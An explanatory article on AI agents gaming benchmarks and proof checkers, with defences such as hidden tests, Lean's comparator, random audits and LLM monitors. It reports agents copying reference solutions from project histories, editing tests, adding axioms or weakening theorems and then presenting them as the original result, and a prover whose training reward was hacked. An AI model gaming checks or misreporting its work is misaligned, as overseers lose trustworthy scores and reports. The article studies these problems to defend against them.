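Agents also cheat on benchmarks that they could pass honestly. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. Language models read each run and marked it as a violation only if they found evidence that the agent had knowingly exploited the grading or misrepresented its work. Many violations involved finding the reference solution in a project's version history. The table gives the share of passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks with at least one violation.

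| Model | Passed tasks | With a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The lower rates in the newest models may not mean that they are more honest, because access to the internet and to project histories varied between runs, and Luo and colleagues did not correct for this. Rates on Terminal-Bench 2.1 were far lower, at most 13%, so the 73% is partly due to SWE-Bench Pro itself.

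A model that commits a violation on a task might still have been able to solve it honestly. Fable 5.1 passed 36 tasks, including 24 on which Fable 5 had a violation. Fable 5.1 had violations on only four tasks, so it passed at least 20 of those 24 without one. Fable 5 could probably have solved many of them honestly too. So although copied answers may have contributed to the rise in SWE-Bench Pro scores, it would be wrong to subtract every violation from a model's score.

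### False progress in Lean

A proving agent can make false progress even when Lean accepts every file. Asked to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, it could add an axiom that asserts the result, redefine "even" so that every number qualifies, or prove a weaker theorem instead. *QED* (2026) reports that in tests of agents on open mathematical problems, models sometimes strengthened an assumption, weakened the conclusion or proved a special case, then presented the result as the original theorem.

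Training can make such behaviour routine. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a proving model whose reward depended on whether Lean accepted the file and whether the target theorem was unchanged. The model could still edit the material around the theorem. About 80 steps into training, its pass rate surged. The researchers investigated, wrote a stricter check for cheating in the structure of the proof, and restarted training from step 80 with that check in the reward. They compared the two versions of the model on 1,024 training problems.

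| Requirement | Original reward | Repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| The stricter check also finds no cheating | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The repair made the model much worse by the original measure but raised the number of valid proofs from 286 to 499 by the stricter one. Because both versions came from the same point in training, this is an unusually clear case of a score rising while useful work suffers.

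Models can also exploit faults in Lean itself. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug, since fixed, that let a command report success without the usual kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on the bug.

In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) used agents to translate a logic textbook into about 85,000 lines of Lean. They based their checks on the idea that the number of sorries (placeholders for missing proofs) "is not a quality metric". The project treated a faithful statement with a missing proof as progress, and undid any proved statement that turned out to be unfaithful.

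Before agents built on a declaration, the system tried to refute it or to find absurd objects that satisfied it. If it succeeded, agents repaired the definition, redid the proofs that depended on it, and checked that the repair hadn't narrowed the claim. Reviewers compared each finished theorem with the textbook, the original plan and earlier versions of the code. They also kept a list of 13 kinds of unfaithful statement that had got into the project. One kind replaced a particular object with a claim that some suitable object exists.

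The project also produced a benchmark with its own rules for submitted proofs. A proof fails if it changes the statement, contains a sorry or adds an axiom. A program grades new translations of the textbook by comparing each definition and statement with the project's own version.

This took Feng and colleagues about six person-months of expert time, and they rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, assumptions and core theorems themselves. The choice of measure can also change the reported success rate considerably. The paper reports that 86% of theorems and lemmas were proved, but elsewhere that 81 of 145, or 56%, have fully verified proofs. The second figure may be lower because it leaves out theorems that rely on unproved results.

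### Paying proving agents bounties

In *Agent Hunt*, Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban (2026) had four agents compete for rewards by proving theorems in Megalodon, a proof checker similar in purpose to Lean. They put bounties totaling 45,000 simulated dollars on theorems from the algebraic topology chapters of a textbook. An agent could reserve a theorem for 24 hours by paying 10% of its bounty, with a limit of ten reserved theorems. It could also offer its own bounties for smaller results.

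The shared file grew from 19,000 to 121,000 lines in under three days, or about 39,000 lines a day. An earlier project with a single agent had averaged about 7,000 lines a day. The agents were still far from finishing the chapters, but they proved some substantial theorems and used each other's lemmas. For example, Alice's proof that the fundamental group is a group relied on 11 small theorems that Bob had proved without any bounty.

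Competition also wasted work. Bob had nearly finished a 3,716-line proof of a theorem that he couldn't reserve because he already held ten reservations. Alice replaced it with a complete proof and took the bounty. Bob got no share, even though the rules were against modifying another agent's partial proof. A system that paid for partial contributions would have given him some of the bounty.

Charlie collected bounties for wrong theorems after using the wrong version of Megalodon. People discovered this during manual checks, reset Charlie's balance and tightened the rules. Badly set bounties also misdirected work. For example, Charlie once wrote 800 lines to prove a textbook exercise for a bounty of 10.

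The researchers fixed every definition and theorem statement in advance so that agents couldn't collect a bounty by making a theorem easier. Fixing them was probably necessary, but it also preserved mistakes. The definition of sine and cosine was so loose that the constants 0 and 1 satisfied it. This is probably one reason the agents failed to prove a central theorem about the circle, which their proof of Brouwer's fixed point theorem depends on. No comparable group of agents worked without bounties, so the experiment can't show whether competition sped up the work or increased duplication overall.

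### Hidden and refreshed tests

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating on the impossible SWE-bench tasks to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks, probably because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Zhong and colleagues found that letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on ordinary tasks. It helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it didn't stop agents from writing code that worked only for the tested cases.

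*Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple restrictions on the test environment cut reward hacking by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88%, without lowering task success. But blocking one way to cheat can easily leave another open. Luo and colleagues repaired a SWE-Bench Pro task by removing the answer from the project's history, which stopped the original cheat. In one of seven new attempts, however, an agent found another copy of the protected test elsewhere. They therefore recommend running new attempts after every repair, although they tested this on only three tasks.

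New tests also correct for scores that are high by luck. If a developer selects the best of 1,000 attempts on one set of tests and measures it again on another, the second score is a fair estimate because its errors didn't influence the choice. The main drawback is the expert time needed to write the tests, as with FrontierCode, and a new set no longer gives a fair estimate once developers have used it to choose between models.

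Prompts are a much easier remedy, but they are unreliable. The strictest instructions cut GPT-5's cheating on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%, but similar changes on SWE-bench lowered it only from 66% to 54%. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions, and a prompt about valid methods reduced the rate by only 6.2 points. Letting agents end an impossible SWE-bench task by asking for human help worked better for some models. GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating rate changed much less.

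### Comparison with a trusted statement

For proofs, the best defence is to write the theorem statement before the agent starts and keep it out of the agent's control. Lean's manual recommends this for high-risk cases, such as proof competitions with large rewards. A tool called comparator then checks the agent's proof against the trusted statement. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, a successful check guarantees that the agent proved the same theorem, that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts it. The guarantee assumes that the kernel is correct and that the proof can't escape the tool's sandbox.

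Under this approach, an agent's reports of its own success don't affect its score. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes a system that needs this protection because its agents can rewrite code close to the scoring program. A fixed program rechecks every proof before the proof can affect the score. Reservoir's *Lean Eval*, a public benchmark, follows the same principle, and comparator's verdict alone determines whether a problem counts as solved.

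Comparator protects strongly against added axioms and altered statements, but someone still has to make sure the trusted statement is correct. A member of the Lean community warned that people could easily make the mistake of generating it from an untrusted AI's output. The check also doesn't test whether the agent's own definitions are useful to later projects. In benchmarks that grade translations, a reference version can also be too strict. Feng and colleagues accept that their program rejects some correct answers.

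### Random expert audits

Random audits can uncover problems that no automatic check anticipates. If 5% of a project's merged changes are worthless, an expert who examines 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Random selection matters because otherwise people and agents could take care only with the work they expect someone to inspect. Estimating the rate precisely requires a larger sample. Finding three bad changes in 60 suggests a rate of 5%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 14%.

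Experts are expensive and don't always agree. Two of Luo's colleagues independently labelled 39 runs and agreed in 34 cases on whether a pass was earned. In the other five, the same person was always the harsher judge. Language models can read far more runs, but the monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught only 42% to 65% of cheating on SWE-bench tasks, compared with 86% to 89% on the simpler LiveCodeBench tasks. Having a language model monitor every change, while experts check a random sample that includes changes the model approved, would probably find more cheating than either method alone.

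### Paired and unrewarded measures

A second measure can make a score harder to inflate if cheating on the first measure usually worsens the second. The number of merged pull requests and the share later undone are a poor pair, because splitting one good change into three pull requests raises the number merged and lowers the share undone. Neither measure captures any extra work this creates for reviewers.

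Missing proofs and unfinished targets are a better pair of measures to track together. In the MIP* = RE project, turning a hard step into an assumption reduced the number of missing proofs (sorries) but left the target unfinished in the blueprint. To use this pair, someone has to keep the blueprint accurate. This evidence comes from individual projects and doesn't show that people or agents cheat less when someone watches two measures.

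Nobody has a direct reason to inflate a measure that carries no reward. In the training of LongCat-Flash-Prover, the stricter check revealed the problem because the original model had never been rewarded for passing it. Once the researchers added the check to the reward, training could also favour proofs that exploited gaps in it, and they would need another independent check to detect this. A company has the same difficulty if it uses an expert audit to spot inflated counts, then pays bonuses for good audit results. Leaving a measure unrewarded makes it less useful as an incentive, and this approach works only as long as managers and developers avoid optimising for the measure indirectly.
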